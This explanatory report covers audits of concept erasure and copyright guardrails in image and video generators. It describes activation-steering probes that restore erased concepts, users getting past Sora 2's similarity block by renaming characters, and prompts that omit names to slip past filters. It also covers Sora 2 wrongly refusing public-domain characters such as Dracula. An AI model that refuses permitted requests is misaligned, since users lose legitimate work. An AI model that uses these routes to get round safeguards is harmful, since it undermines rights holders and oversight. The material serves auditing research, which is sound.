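Most recovery probes change an erased model's inputs and examine the images it produces. Anyone with the weights can also compare the activations inside the original and erased models, then change some of them to see whether the target returns. In November 2026, Shi, Wei and colleagues introduced a test of this kind, SAE-Audit, in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* It chooses which activations to change using a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a tool that some methods use for erasure. Zhuan Shi and Lu Wei had earlier led the work on NLCE and the EMMA benchmark.

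### How SAE-Audit works

The test uses pairs of prompts that differ only in the target, such as "a photo of a cat on a busy city sidewalk" and the same sentence with "dog". The original and erased models receive both prompts with the same random start. The researchers keep a pair only if the original model draws a cat when asked for one and no cat when asked for a dog, and the erased model draws no cat.

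They then pick three of 38 places in the denoising network where the original model responds strongly to the target, and train a sparse autoencoder at each. They train the autoencoders only on the original model's activations, so they can describe both models with the same features.

For each feature, the researchers compute the average difference in activity between cat and dog prompts. Call it μ_N in the original model and μ_E in the erased one. They look for features with a large, consistent difference that shrank after erasure:

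V = A · (1 − R)

A is the size of μ_N divided by its standard deviation across prompts and random starts. R is μ_E / μ_N, limited to between 0 and 1. Suppose a feature's average difference is 2 in the original model, with a standard deviation of 1, and 0.5 in the erased model. Then A is 2, R is 0.25 and V is 1.5. If erasure had reduced the difference only to 1.8, V would be 0.2.

The ten features with the highest V at each place go into the intervention, thirty in all. While the erased model generates a picture, the program changes its activations h at each place to

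h′ = h + α · d

where d is the direction in which the original model's differences on those ten features would push the activations. The program adds the same d at every denoising step and at every location in the picture, whatever the prompt. The researchers choose the strength α, between 0.5 and 32, on one set of scenes and test on another.

Any large disturbance might change the pictures, so they also run a control that assigns the same values, shuffled, to an equal number of random features. They count a concept as recovered if the selected features beat the random ones in a statistical test and the share of pictures showing the target is at least 20 percentage points higher.

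### Which concepts came back

Shi and colleagues tested six erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, including UCE, MACE and both versions of ESD. The thirteen concepts were four objects, four painters' styles, three characters (Pikachu, Spider-Man and a Stormtrooper), the ASICS logo and nudity. None was a real person's face. The researchers could test 67 of the 78 combinations of method and concept. In the other eleven, the erased model still drew the target too often to leave enough usable prompts.

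| Target | Combinations tested | Recovered | Original model | Chosen features | Random features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 23 | 21 | 100% | 68% | 4% |
| Nudity | 5 | 5 | 91% | 66% | 1 in 20 |
| Styles | 19 | 5 | 71% | 24% | 1% |
| Characters and logo | 20 | 9 | 94% | 17% | 1% |

The last three columns give the average share of pictures in which a detector found the target. The target returned in 26 of the 28 combinations for objects and nudity, but in 14 of the 39 for styles, characters and the logo.

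These counts are generous because Shi and colleagues ran every combination twice, with two rules for choosing the three places in the network, and counted a recovery if either run succeeded. One rule gave 22 recoveries, the other gave 37, and the two together gave 40. The percentages in the table come from the more successful rule.

Another control boosted features whose response to the target had survived erasure. With the less successful rule, this brought the target back in 4% of pictures on average, compared with 22% for features that erasure had weakened. The effect therefore depends on boosting the weakened features.

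Eight of the thirteen concepts returned after ESD-x, which edits only cross-attention, and five returned after ESD-u, which edits the other layers. The difference is small, but it fits the account that edits to cross-attention work by avoidance.

### Are styles and characters erased more thoroughly?

Several of the study's other results count against the conclusion that erasure goes deeper for styles and characters than for objects, though the table alone might suggest it.

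Nine of the eleven excluded combinations involved styles, characters or the logo. For example, after erasure with the method SPEED, the model still drew Van Gogh's style in 92% of the cases where the original model had. Counting all eleven as cases where the target remained would raise the totals to 10 of 24 for styles and 13 of 24 for characters and the logo. The total for objects would still be much higher, at 22 of 24.

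The researchers also recovered styles better when they added the average difference in all the activations at each place, instead of choosing thirty features. This dense direction brought back the brushwork of Van Gogh, Monet and the German Expressionist Ernst Ludwig Kirchner. After ESD-u, the detector found Monet's style in 88% of pictures with the dense direction and in none with the thirty features. For Van Gogh after UCE, the figures were 65% and 15%. By a slightly looser criterion, the dense direction recovered nine of the 14 combinations for these three painters, and the thirty features recovered none.

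A failed probe therefore doesn't show that a style is gone. A painter's style may involve small changes to many features, so any ten of them capture little of it. The result also depends on the rule for choosing places. Seurat's style never returned under one rule, but returned after all five testable methods under the other. Textual inversion also recovered Van Gogh, Kirchner and Pikachu in cases where the thirty features had failed.

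All five style recoveries were of Seurat, but they may have recovered only pointillism, the technique of painting in small dots of colour for which he is known, rather than his own style. The detector chose among 40 artists and five generic labels, none of which was pointillism. When the researchers added the label "a pointillist painting", the share of pictures classed as Seurat's fell from 94% to 19% for the model erased with ESD-x, and from 78% to 22% for the one erased with UCE. The original model's pictures mostly kept the Seurat label, so they evidently had features of his style besides the dots.

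The timing of the intervention supports the same conclusion. After erasure with ESD-x, adding the signal only in the second half of denoising produced a "Seurat" in 88% of pictures, compared with 6% when it was added only in the first half. The early steps settle the layout, so the intervention probably restored a surface texture. A model never trained on Seurat could have learned that texture from other pointillists, such as Paul Signac.

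Detectors can also count an object as present when the picture is poor. In some of the bicycle tests, the detector found a bicycle in every picture, but repeated bicycle frames filled the images and the person in the prompt appeared in only 1% of them. Some of the failed cat pictures contained fur but no cat. An automatic check found that the rest of the scene survived well enough in 31 of the 40 recovered combinations.

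### A fresh test

Shi and colleagues call their main results exploratory because they made some decisions after seeing test results. Test pictures influenced how they calculated the direction, and the second rule for choosing places reused scenes they had already inspected. They also relaxed the entry requirement for Kirchner after seeing how few usable prompts were left.

They therefore rebuilt one combination, cats erased with UCE, and fixed every setting before generating pictures of new scenes. The detector found a cat in 7 of 48 pictures with the chosen features and in 0 of 48 with random ones. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but at about 15 percentage points it would not have counted as a recovery in the main study, where the same combination scored 76%. The new test was harder because it kept prompts on which the original model failed. The original model passed in only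 21 of 48 cases, so the intervention restored about a third of its performance.

The audit could also have used a better method to choose its features. In a separate comparison on the same 48 cases, its features produced 8 cats, while features chosen with *SAeUron*'s scoring method produced 21, as many as the original model.

Three people also rated a sample of cat pictures made after UCE. They judged whether each picture showed a recognisable cat and whether the rest of the scene matched the prompt. Ten of 20 pictures with the chosen features met both criteria, compared with 1 of 20 with random features and 16 of 20 from the original model. This is better evidence that whole cats can return than a detector score, but it covers only one concept and one erasure method.

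A small pilot on FLUX gave less clear results. After the researchers erased the English springer, a dog breed, the detector found it in 11 of 48 pictures with the chosen features, 8 with random features and 6 with no intervention. The difference of three pictures between chosen and random features could easily be chance, although the detector's average confidence was also a little higher, at 14% compared with 11%.

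### A signal taken from the original model

The direction d comes from the original model, so it carries information about the target into the erased one. Shi and colleagues demonstrated this by adding an early version of the cat direction to a model from which ESD-x had erased cats, then prompting it for dogs. A cat appeared in 29 of 40 pictures, compared with 3 of 40 with random features. The direction was evidently enough to specify a cat without help from the prompt.

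The program adds the same signal at every location, though, so the signal doesn't specify where the ears and tail should go. When a whole cat appears, the erased model must have supplied the arrangement, perhaps partly from what it learned about other animals. The researchers leave open how much information about cats the erased model retained.

The control from the recovery experiments, a model that never learned the target, is hard to use here. A separately trained model would arrange its activations differently, so the original model's direction would probably not represent the target in it. Researchers could instead briefly fine-tune the original model on a new character, extract the direction for that character, and add it to the activations of the model as it was before fine-tuning. If the character appeared, the direction itself would be supplying most of the information needed to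 generate it.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes an illusion in which copying activations along a chosen direction can change a model's output through a route the model does not normally use. Suppose one unit rises from 0 to 1 when the prompt mentions a cat but has no connection to the output, while another is connected to the output but normally stays at 0. Copying the change along the diagonal between them adds 0.5 to each, and the second unit then changes the output.

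When an erased cat reappears, it could likewise have come through a route that the original model never used, and Shi and colleagues accept that their signal may bypass the normal route. According to *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), other researchers have replied that such effects can still be meaningful. Any route that brings the target back is a problem for a developer worried about misuse, while the choice of route matters more to someone who wants to know what the edit did.

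### Features that detect but do not control

A sparse autoencoder can recognise a concept well without giving good control over it. In *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models*, Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) tested four methods that erase objects by pushing features to negative values. The features located the objects well, but an automatic judge found visible flaws, such as grey patches, in 43% to 61% of the resulting pictures, compared with 1% to 2% without erasure. When they used the features only to find the object, and replaced the activations there with others from the same picture, the rate fell to between 8% and 23%.

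Cassano and colleagues attribute the flaws to activations outside the model's normal range. With *SAeUron* at a typical strength, about 28% of the values fell outside that range. With SAE-Audit, 0.4% did by a somewhat different measure, compared with 0.2% in the erased model before the intervention. The recovered cats are therefore less likely to be side effects of a badly disturbed network, although values that are normal individually can still form an abnormal combination.

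Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *D-Scope* that interpreting a feature in a diffusion transformer, a newer type of generator, doesn't show that the feature can control generation. So when SAE-Audit fails to restore Pikachu, the features may be poor controls for Pikachu.

### Suppression and deletion in image classifiers

Similar audits of image classifiers are easier to interpret because it is practical to retrain a classifier without the target. *Suppression or Deletion* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) defines deletion as the complete removal of a class's representations from every layer. Under suppression, the representations remain in the middle layers and are hidden only at the output.

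To tell the two apart, they show the same picture to the original and edited classifiers, select the features most specific to the missing class, and move the edited model's values towards the original's:

z_new = z_edited + α · (z_original − z_edited)

Setting α = 1 would copy the original value. They use α = 10, so a feature at 2 in the original model and 0 in the edited one ends up at 20. For eight of the twelve methods they tested, accuracy on the missing class rose above 80% at one or more layers on both datasets.

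One of those eight was retraining on the remaining classes. The retrained model recognised no birds, but after the intervention it labelled more than 95% of bird pictures correctly. Jang and colleagues explain that retraining started from a network pretrained on a large image collection, whose general features survived. That is plausible, but the restored values also came from a model that had just processed a bird picture, so the probe may have supplied the answer. A method that resets whole layers scored 0% after the intervention, which the researchers count as deletion. The reset layers may instead have learned a different arrangement of features and become unable to use the original model's signal.

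*An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026) trains a simple classifier on the edited model's own hidden features, without importing activations, and recovers the forgotten classes. This shows that the features still distinguish the classes, though general features might do so even in a model that had never seen those classes. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) examines the weights instead and reports that supposedly erased knowledge persists there. The knowledge returned during further training on unrelated data, as erased styles did in the UnlearnCanvas tests.

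An edit can also leave traces that identify its target. *Your Unlearning Gives You Away* (2026) presents a method for identifying which concepts, and how many, a developer has erased from a diffusion model, without generating a picture. Such traces show what the developer tried to erase, but they could appear whether the concept was removed or only suppressed.

Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, come closest to the reference standard. They trained ten classifiers from scratch without one class, then measured how closely other models' representations of pictures of that class matched those of the ten, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Another classifier trained without the class averaged 0.80, while the original model scored 0.58. After editing with the method SCRUB, the original model no longer recognised any pictures of the class, but its score fell to 0.52. By this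 measure, the edit had moved it slightly further from models trained without the class.

However, a low score doesn't show that the class is still there. Another method, UNSIR, scored 0.02 because it had damaged the model so badly that the model recognised only 28% of pictures from the classes it was meant to keep. A score within the range of the retrained models doesn't prove removal either, and Yong and colleagues treat it only as a failure to detect a difference.

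## Evidence from commercial image generators

Most companies that sell image generation don't release their models' weights, so outsiders can't inspect the activations of Google's Nano Banana or OpenAI's GPT Image 1. They can only send requests, count the refusals and examine the images returned. This tests the whole service, in which a language model may rewrite the request and a detector may check the result. Such tests are good evidence of what customers can get, but much weaker evidence of what the image model itself can still draw.

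### Sony AI's audit

In March 2026, Hoag and colleagues ran the most systematic published test. Their 201 targets were celebrities, cartoon and manga characters, superheroes and villains, video game characters, and company logos. They used nine prompts for each target, 1,809 in all. Three contained the target's name, in two cases followed by a description. The other six left the name out and used keywords or a description of about 30 or 60 words. Llama 3.1-8B, a small language model, wrote the keywords and descriptions. Each generator made two pictures for every prompt it accepted, and a vision-language model judged whether they showed a recognisable character, celebrity or logo.

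Of the fourteen generators, the three downloadable ones refused nothing. Refusal rates for the eleven commercial services varied enormously.

| Company | Services tested | Share of prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Stability AI | Stable Image Core, Stable Image Ultra, Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 1% each |
| Google | Imagen 4, Imagen 3, Nano Banana | 5%, 6%, 11% |
| OpenAI | DALL·E 3, GPT Image 1 | 11%, 16% |
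| Runway | Gen-4 Image | 31% |
| Amazon | Nova Canvas, Titan Image G2 | 37%, 50% |

Services from the same company had fairly similar rates, which suggests that they share guardrails or at least a policy.

These totals depend on the mix of prompts, and two thirds of the prompts left out the name. Gen-4 Image, Nova Canvas and Titan all refused about 80% of the named prompts. Their totals imply that they refused roughly 7%, 16% and 35% of the indirect ones, respectively. Runway's guardrail therefore seems to depend mostly on names, while Titan's also blocks many prompts without them. The average refusal rate for indirect prompts, 7 to 8%, includes the three downloadable models. For the commercial services alone it would be 9 or 10%, which is still low.

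Most of the generators produced recognisable protected content for 30% to 45% of the prompts. All did so for more than 10%, and six for more than 40%. The average was about 50% for named prompts and 27 to 28% for indirect ones. Refused prompts count in the denominator, so a service can lower its rate by refusing more prompts. For example, a service that refused half the prompts and produced protected content for 15% of all prompts would have produced it for 30% of those it accepted.

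The percentages are rough because the detector makes many mistakes, but the basic finding doesn't depend on it. *How to Evaluate and Mitigate IP Infringement in Visual Generative AI?* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used human judges and six characters, and also found that leading generators drew protected characters from descriptions alone.

Some of the prompts probably made the guardrails look better or worse than they would in ordinary use. The named prompts also gave the target's category and origin, as in "comic superhero/villain - DC Comics", which may have triggered extra refusals. Some of the descriptions were wrong. One gave Wonder Woman "long, flowing golden hair", although her hair is black, and another gave Daniel Craig dark hair. Accurate descriptions might have produced recognisable pictures more often. Sony also has an interest in the subject because it owns characters, including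 Aloy, a video game heroine on the list.

### Which targets the services blocked

The three strictest services refused only 1% to 2% of the prompts for logos, but about 30% to 70% of those in each of the other four categories. They also reproduced logos more often than content from any other category. DALL·E 3 was the exception among the commercial services, refusing 24% of logo prompts, its highest rate for any category. Superheroes and villains had the highest refusal rate on average, and were the only category for which Imagen 3 and Imagen 4 had a rate above 5%.

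This pattern seems to reflect business decisions more than a limit on what software can detect. A logo is a fairly fixed design, so it should be easier to recognise than a superhero who can appear in any pose. Companies may worry less about logos, or may want customers to be able to put their own logos in a picture. An overall refusal rate does not show these choices, and a service's record on Batman is a poor guide to whether it protects Adidas.

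Celebrities had the second-lowest refusal rate on average, yet the generators reproduced them far less often than anything else. Hoag and colleagues suggest several possible reasons: the descriptions were rather generic, companies may have removed celebrities from the training data or erased their faces, and a service may alter a face before returning the picture. The generic descriptions probably explain much of the result for indirect prompts.

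The services refused prompts for famous targets only 1.2 times as often as prompts for less famous ones. That is surprising if they rely on lists of names, which would presumably start with the best known. But Llama also chose the targets, so even the "less mainstream" ones were well known enough for a small language model to name. An obscure character from a regional picture book might get no protection. The generators reproduced famous targets 1.7 times as often, perhaps partly because the detector was better at recognizing them. Whether a target came from the East or the West made little difference.

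### What an outside test cannot see

When one of these services refuses a request, it returns only an error code for content moderation. The request may have matched a list of names, a classifier may have flagged it as risky, or the service may have made the picture and then blocked it. Titan refused 29% of the 30-word descriptions and 42% of the 60-word ones. A longer description gives a request filter more text to check, but it may also produce a better likeness, which a picture filter would be more likely to block. Response times might help to show which filter was responsible, since an immediate refusal probably came before any picture existed.

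A picture without the target is even harder to interpret. The service may have rewritten "Mario" as "a cheerful plumber", its developer may have left Mario out of the training data or erased him from the weights, or the prompt may have been too vague for any model to draw him. All of these would count as the same success in an audit.

Still, the examples that Hoag and colleagues published for individual targets give some clues. They show the results of four prompts, two named and two indirect, on all fourteen generators. For Wonder Woman, the generators refused 15 of the 56 requests and returned 41 pictures, and the detector recognised her in 40 of them. At least 12 of those 40 came from prompts without her name, since only 28 requests used it. Refusals account for all but one of the requests that did not produce a recognisable picture of her, as one would expect if the models could still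 draw her.

The result for Daniel Craig is more ambiguous. The generators refused only 7 of the 56 requests, and the detector found him in 19 of the 49 pictures they returned. Possible reasons it did not find him in the other 30 are erasure, careful filtering of the training data, or the wrong hair colour.

Companies could settle such questions by switching off one guardrail at a time and resending the same prompts. Hoag and colleagues note that a controlled experiment like this would be needed to show how much the guardrails reduce protected content. Companies publish less specific information. Google's guidelines describe celebrity checks on both the prompt and the picture. OpenAI's documentation for DALL·E 3 lists five safety measures but mentions intellectual property only under prompt rewriting.

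The audit also covers the services at only one point in time. Several were already old in March 2026, and OpenAI has since released ChatGPT Images 2.5. The researchers used developer APIs, so the consumer apps may behave differently.

### VN.ai's ranking

VN.ai, a start-up that checks AI generators for copyright infringement, published its first quarterly report in October 2026. According to a Russian summary, Фильм Про's *Midjourney возглавила антирейтинг нейросетей по нарушению авторских прав голливудских студий*, all 15 models tested drew protected characters at least once when the prompt didn't name them. Midjourney v8.1 reproduced the film studios' characters most often.

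The summary also gives two failure rates for "brand safety", which means keeping characters out of unsuitable scenes, such as ones with violence or drug use. Midjourney failed on 37% of text prompts. MiniMax H3, a Chinese video model, failed in 55% of cases when the tester supplied a starting image. These rates can't be compared with Sony AI's 30% to 45%, because a generator could draw Mickey Mouse from every prompt and still have a perfect brand-safety record if it never put him in an unsuitable scene.

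The finding that all 15 models failed at least once agrees with Sony AI's audit, but it reveals little because even a good filter will miss something given enough prompts. The ranking is more informative, though it comes from a company that sells this kind of testing and gains if studios and developers think they need it. The report is still worth considering, but its results depend heavily on the prompts and the method of judging, and the summary doesn't give either.

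VN.ai's founder, Nelson Chu, thinks developers allow famous characters because they attract paying users. The lawsuit that Disney, Universal and others brought against MiniMax in September 2025 offers some support for this. Bloomberg Government's *Disney’s Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation* reports that the studios accused MiniMax of marketing its service's ability to copy famous characters under the slogan "a Hollywood studio in your pocket". If Chu is right, a high rate of protected content in a generator's output may be partly due to the company's having little interest in blocking it, rather than to the difficulty of doing so.

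### Sora 2 and its similarity notice

OpenAI's video generator Sora 2 shows how quickly a service can change what it allows. OpenAI launched it as a social media app at the end of September 2025, and copyright owners who didn't want their characters to appear had to opt out. *OpenAI's "Sora" Sparks Copyright and Fair Use Debate* (2025) explains that they could ask OpenAI to block specific characters or flag certain videos, but could not request protection for everything they owned.

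Users of OpenAI's Sora 2 immediately made videos of SpongeBob, Pikachu and many other characters. TheWrap's *OpenAI’s Sora 2 Stresses Hollywood’s Uneasy Alliance With AI* reports that Warner Bros. Discovery complained about characters from *Rick and Morty*, and that Disney told OpenAI to exclude all its property. Within days, the app was apparently blocking prompts related to *South Park*, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI suddenly remembers that copyright law exists*, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised owners more control over their characters.

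About 48 hours after the launch, according to the Marketing AI Institute, Paul Roetzer asked the app for Batman at a baseball game with the Joker pitching. The app refused and showed a notice about similarity to third-party content. It also refused a request for Harry Potter. Its public feed was still full of copyrighted characters from earlier videos.

The speed of the change is only weak evidence of a filter, because some erasure methods edit Stable Diffusion in under a minute. The notice is better evidence. A model from which OpenAI had erased Batman would have returned a video of some other man at a baseball game. The app refused instead, so something had flagged the request or the finished video. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) describes classifiers that screen the prompt and a reasoning model that, after generation, examines the video frames, a description of the scene and a transcript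 of the audio.

Creative Bloq's *Did OpenAI really not see the Sora 2 copyright controversy coming* reports that some users also got around the block by changing characters' names or supplying unofficial images. An image can supply part of the character's appearance, as in the recovery experiments, but a changed name supplies very little of it. If Sora drew the right character from a misspelt name, the model could still generate that character and the guardrail had only blocked requests for it.

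OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hide characters instead of removing them. It later agreed to license more than 200 characters from Disney for AI video, and it would have needed a model that could draw them. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reports that the deal collapsed in March 2026, before any money had changed hands, when OpenAI decided to close Sora. Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* reports that the decision covered both the app and the interface for developers.

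### Refusals of permitted requests

Sora 2 is also the best-documented case of a similarity guardrail that blocked too much. Eight days after launch, 404 Media's *People Are Crashing Out Over Sora 2’s New Guardrails* reported that the app was blocking public-domain characters, including Steamboat Willie and Winnie the Pooh. A request for Dracula hanging out in Paris produced the notice "This content may violate our guardrails concerning similarity to third-party content."

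Anyone may draw the Dracula of Bram Stoker's novel, so refusing to draw him looks like a mistake. The other two refusals are less clearly mistakes, because a model asked for the original version of a character may well draw a later one that is still under copyright. The later version probably appears far more often in its training data. A careful service could generate the picture and then check which version it shows. Blocking the name is easier, but it also stops people from using characters that nobody owns.

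These reports don't show how often such refusals happened. Some users told Creative Bloq's reporters or posted online that constant warnings had made Sora 2 practically useless, but people seldom post about requests that succeed, and some of those who complained were presumably asking for protected characters. In *Sora 2 Pro Moderation Block*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user described three attempts to generate a video from nearly identical images. The first two worked, but the service blocked the third. That shows inconsistent moderation, but the user never learned which rule caused the block.

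OpenAI measures false blocks for other kinds of content. Its system card for Sora 2 reports that 94.6% to 99.1% of harmless material passed across six categories, including self-harm, violence and extremism, but it gives no figure for similarity to third-party content. A filter at the low end of that range would wrongly block about one harmless video in twenty. When few requests involve protected characters, such errors can easily outnumber the correct blocks.

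Sony AI's audit cannot show how often services refuse legitimate requests, because all of its prompts were aimed at a protected target. A service that refused every request would have scored perfectly. A fairer test would add legitimate requests that come close to a protected character, such as an original superhero, a plumber with a moustache or the 1928 Mickey, and report how many of these each service refused.

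### Rules for likenesses and for artists' styles

Companies' published rules are clearer about real people than about characters. When OpenAI launched Sora 2, it didn't let users generate public figures from text, and it blocked videos of any other real person who had not consented. People gave consent by recording themselves for a feature called cameo. They could then limit how others used their cameo, for example by banning videos with political commentary.

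A consent rule like this is hard to enforce with a face recogniser alone, because no company has reference photographs of everybody. Much of the protection for private people probably came from OpenAI's initial restriction on uploads that showed a photorealistic person. The model is unlikely to be able to depict a user's neighbour accurately unless the user supplies a photograph, as they would normally have to do. It may have learned the faces of actors and politicians in training, so users might not need to upload photographs of them.

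There is much less evidence about living artists' styles. The inconsistent refusals of Ghibli pictures in 2025 suggest that OpenAI applied its rule on styles loosely. Sony AI's audit included no artists' styles, so it gives no refusal rate for them. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Sora 2 Will Not Recreate Your Copyrighted Character* suggests that OpenAI may find it easier to block particular characters and styles than to remove them from its training data afterwards. This is plausible, but it applies better to characters, because a company can at least filter their names, while a user can get an imitation of a style without naming anyone.

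The illustrator Axel Scheffler's complaint involves both the copying of a character and the imitation of a style. In November 2026, TechRadar's *The Gruffalo's illustrator is 'seriously considering' suing AI companies* described his reaction to AI pictures of the Gruffalo, the monster he drew for a well-known children's book, in places such as Silicon Valley and Oktoberfest. A filter might recognise the Gruffalo by his features, but it would not stop the same service from drawing a new monster in Scheffler's style. A journalist's test of one character, such as TechRadar's test of ChatGPT and Gemini, can only show what a service did on a particular day, not how often it does so.

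### Seedance and the film studios

In February 2026, the Chinese company ByteDance released the video generator Seedance 2.0. The filmmaker Ruairi Robinson posted a video of Tom Cruise fighting Brad Pitt, which he said had taken a two-line prompt. Disney and other studios sent warnings, and on 20 February their trade body, the Motion Picture Association, sent ByteDance a cease-and-desist letter. Axios' *Motion Picture Association sends cease-and-desist letter to ByteDance over Seedance 2.0* (2026) reports that this was the association's first such letter to a major AI firm. In March, two American senators urged ByteDance to shut the model down, according to Senator Peter Welch's *Welch, Blackburn, Urge ByteDance to Immediately Shut Down ‘Seedance 2.0’* (2026).

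On 17 August, ByteDance and the association ended the dispute, at least for now, by signing a memorandum on stronger safeguards for Seedance and the image generator Seedream. PYMNTS also reported the agreement, citing Reuters. The memorandum covers the models as offered through TikTok, CapCut and Dreamina, according to MLex's *ByteDance, US MPA agree AI safeguards to protect film, TV intellectual property* (2026). PetaPixel's *ByteDance and Hollywood Reach Agreement Over AI Video IP Rights* (2026) adds that the protections were reportedly already in Seedance 2.5 and a new version of Seedream, both released in July.

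Neither side has explained what the safeguards are. The Next Web's *ByteDance signs a copyright pact with Hollywood’s MPA* points out that outsiders therefore can't assess them, and that ByteDance could quietly loosen them. Only tests of the service can show whether the safeguards promised in the memorandum work. The closest thing to such a test is VN.ai's October report, which found that Seedance had improved markedly since the studios' demands, although version 2.5 still drew protected characters from some prompts that didn't name them. Since 2.5 is a new model, the improvement could come from a filter, different training data or both.

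The Next Web calls output filters "the easy part" and describes making a model decline to draw Iron Man as a solvable engineering problem. That is probably true when the prompt contains his name, but much less true when it asks for a billionaire in red and gold flying armour. The results from Sony AI and VN.ai suggest that no major company has yet solved the problem of blocking such descriptions. The article is right that a filter doesn't address the studios' other complaint, that ByteDance had trained Seedance on their films. A service can refuse every request for Iron Man even though its model can still draw him accurately.

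### What Midjourney could block

Disney and Universal sued Midjourney in June 2025. Warner Bros. filed its own suit in September, and a federal court in California later combined the cases. One example in the first complaint is the prompt "Chewbacca, screenshot from movie", according to *Lawsuit filed by Disney & Universal against Midjourney* (Radel-Cormann, 2025).

The two sides disagree about what Midjourney could reasonably prevent. Midjourney has argued that it creates pictures from scratch using patterns it learned in training, and that it can't actively police tens of millions of users, who include the studios themselves. It relies instead on notices from copyright owners, as Bloomberg Government reports. But Midjourney already moderates its service for improper content, and the law firm Sterne Kessler's *The (Media) Empire Strikes Back* lists this among the things that have "backfired"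 in the case. Midjourney will presumably struggle to explain why it can screen for one kind of picture but not another.

The studios have the stronger argument about prompts that name a character. Sony AI didn't test Midjourney, but three other services it tested refused nearly all the named prompts that didn't involve logos. Takedown notices are also a poor substitute for a filter, because each new request for Chewbacca produces a new picture that earlier notices don't cover.

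Midjourney's position is stronger for indirect prompts, since even the strictest service in the audit accepted about two thirds of them. Its argument about permission also has merit. If someone at Warner Bros. uses Midjourney to sketch a scene with Batman, the picture may be legitimate, but Midjourney can't distinguish it from an infringing one by measuring resemblance. It would need to know who was asking, which is possible for a few large customers but not for every fan with a fair use argument.

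By July 2026, Midjourney and the studios were disputing how much the studios had to disclose about their own use of generative AI. A judge had limited disclosure to uses that led to images or video for consumers, and Midjourney wanted that limit lifted (Grant, 2026, *Midjourney strikes back*; Сизов, 2026, *Midjourney*). The company hopes to show that the studios also train AI on other people's work without a licence, which would help its claim that such training is fair use. The studios' lawyer, David Singer, called the request a fishing expedition and said the studios only wanted Midjourney to stop copying their films and shows. The case was still going on in October.

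Midjourney has also requested every prompt that the studios entered into its service and every picture they got back, not only the ones they say infringe. The pictures in the complaint prove that Midjourney could draw the characters, but the full set would help measure how readily it did so. If the studios' staff got a recognisable Chewbacca on nearly every attempt, ordinary users probably would too, but if they needed hundreds of attempts for each example, accidental copies would be much rarer than the complaint suggests.
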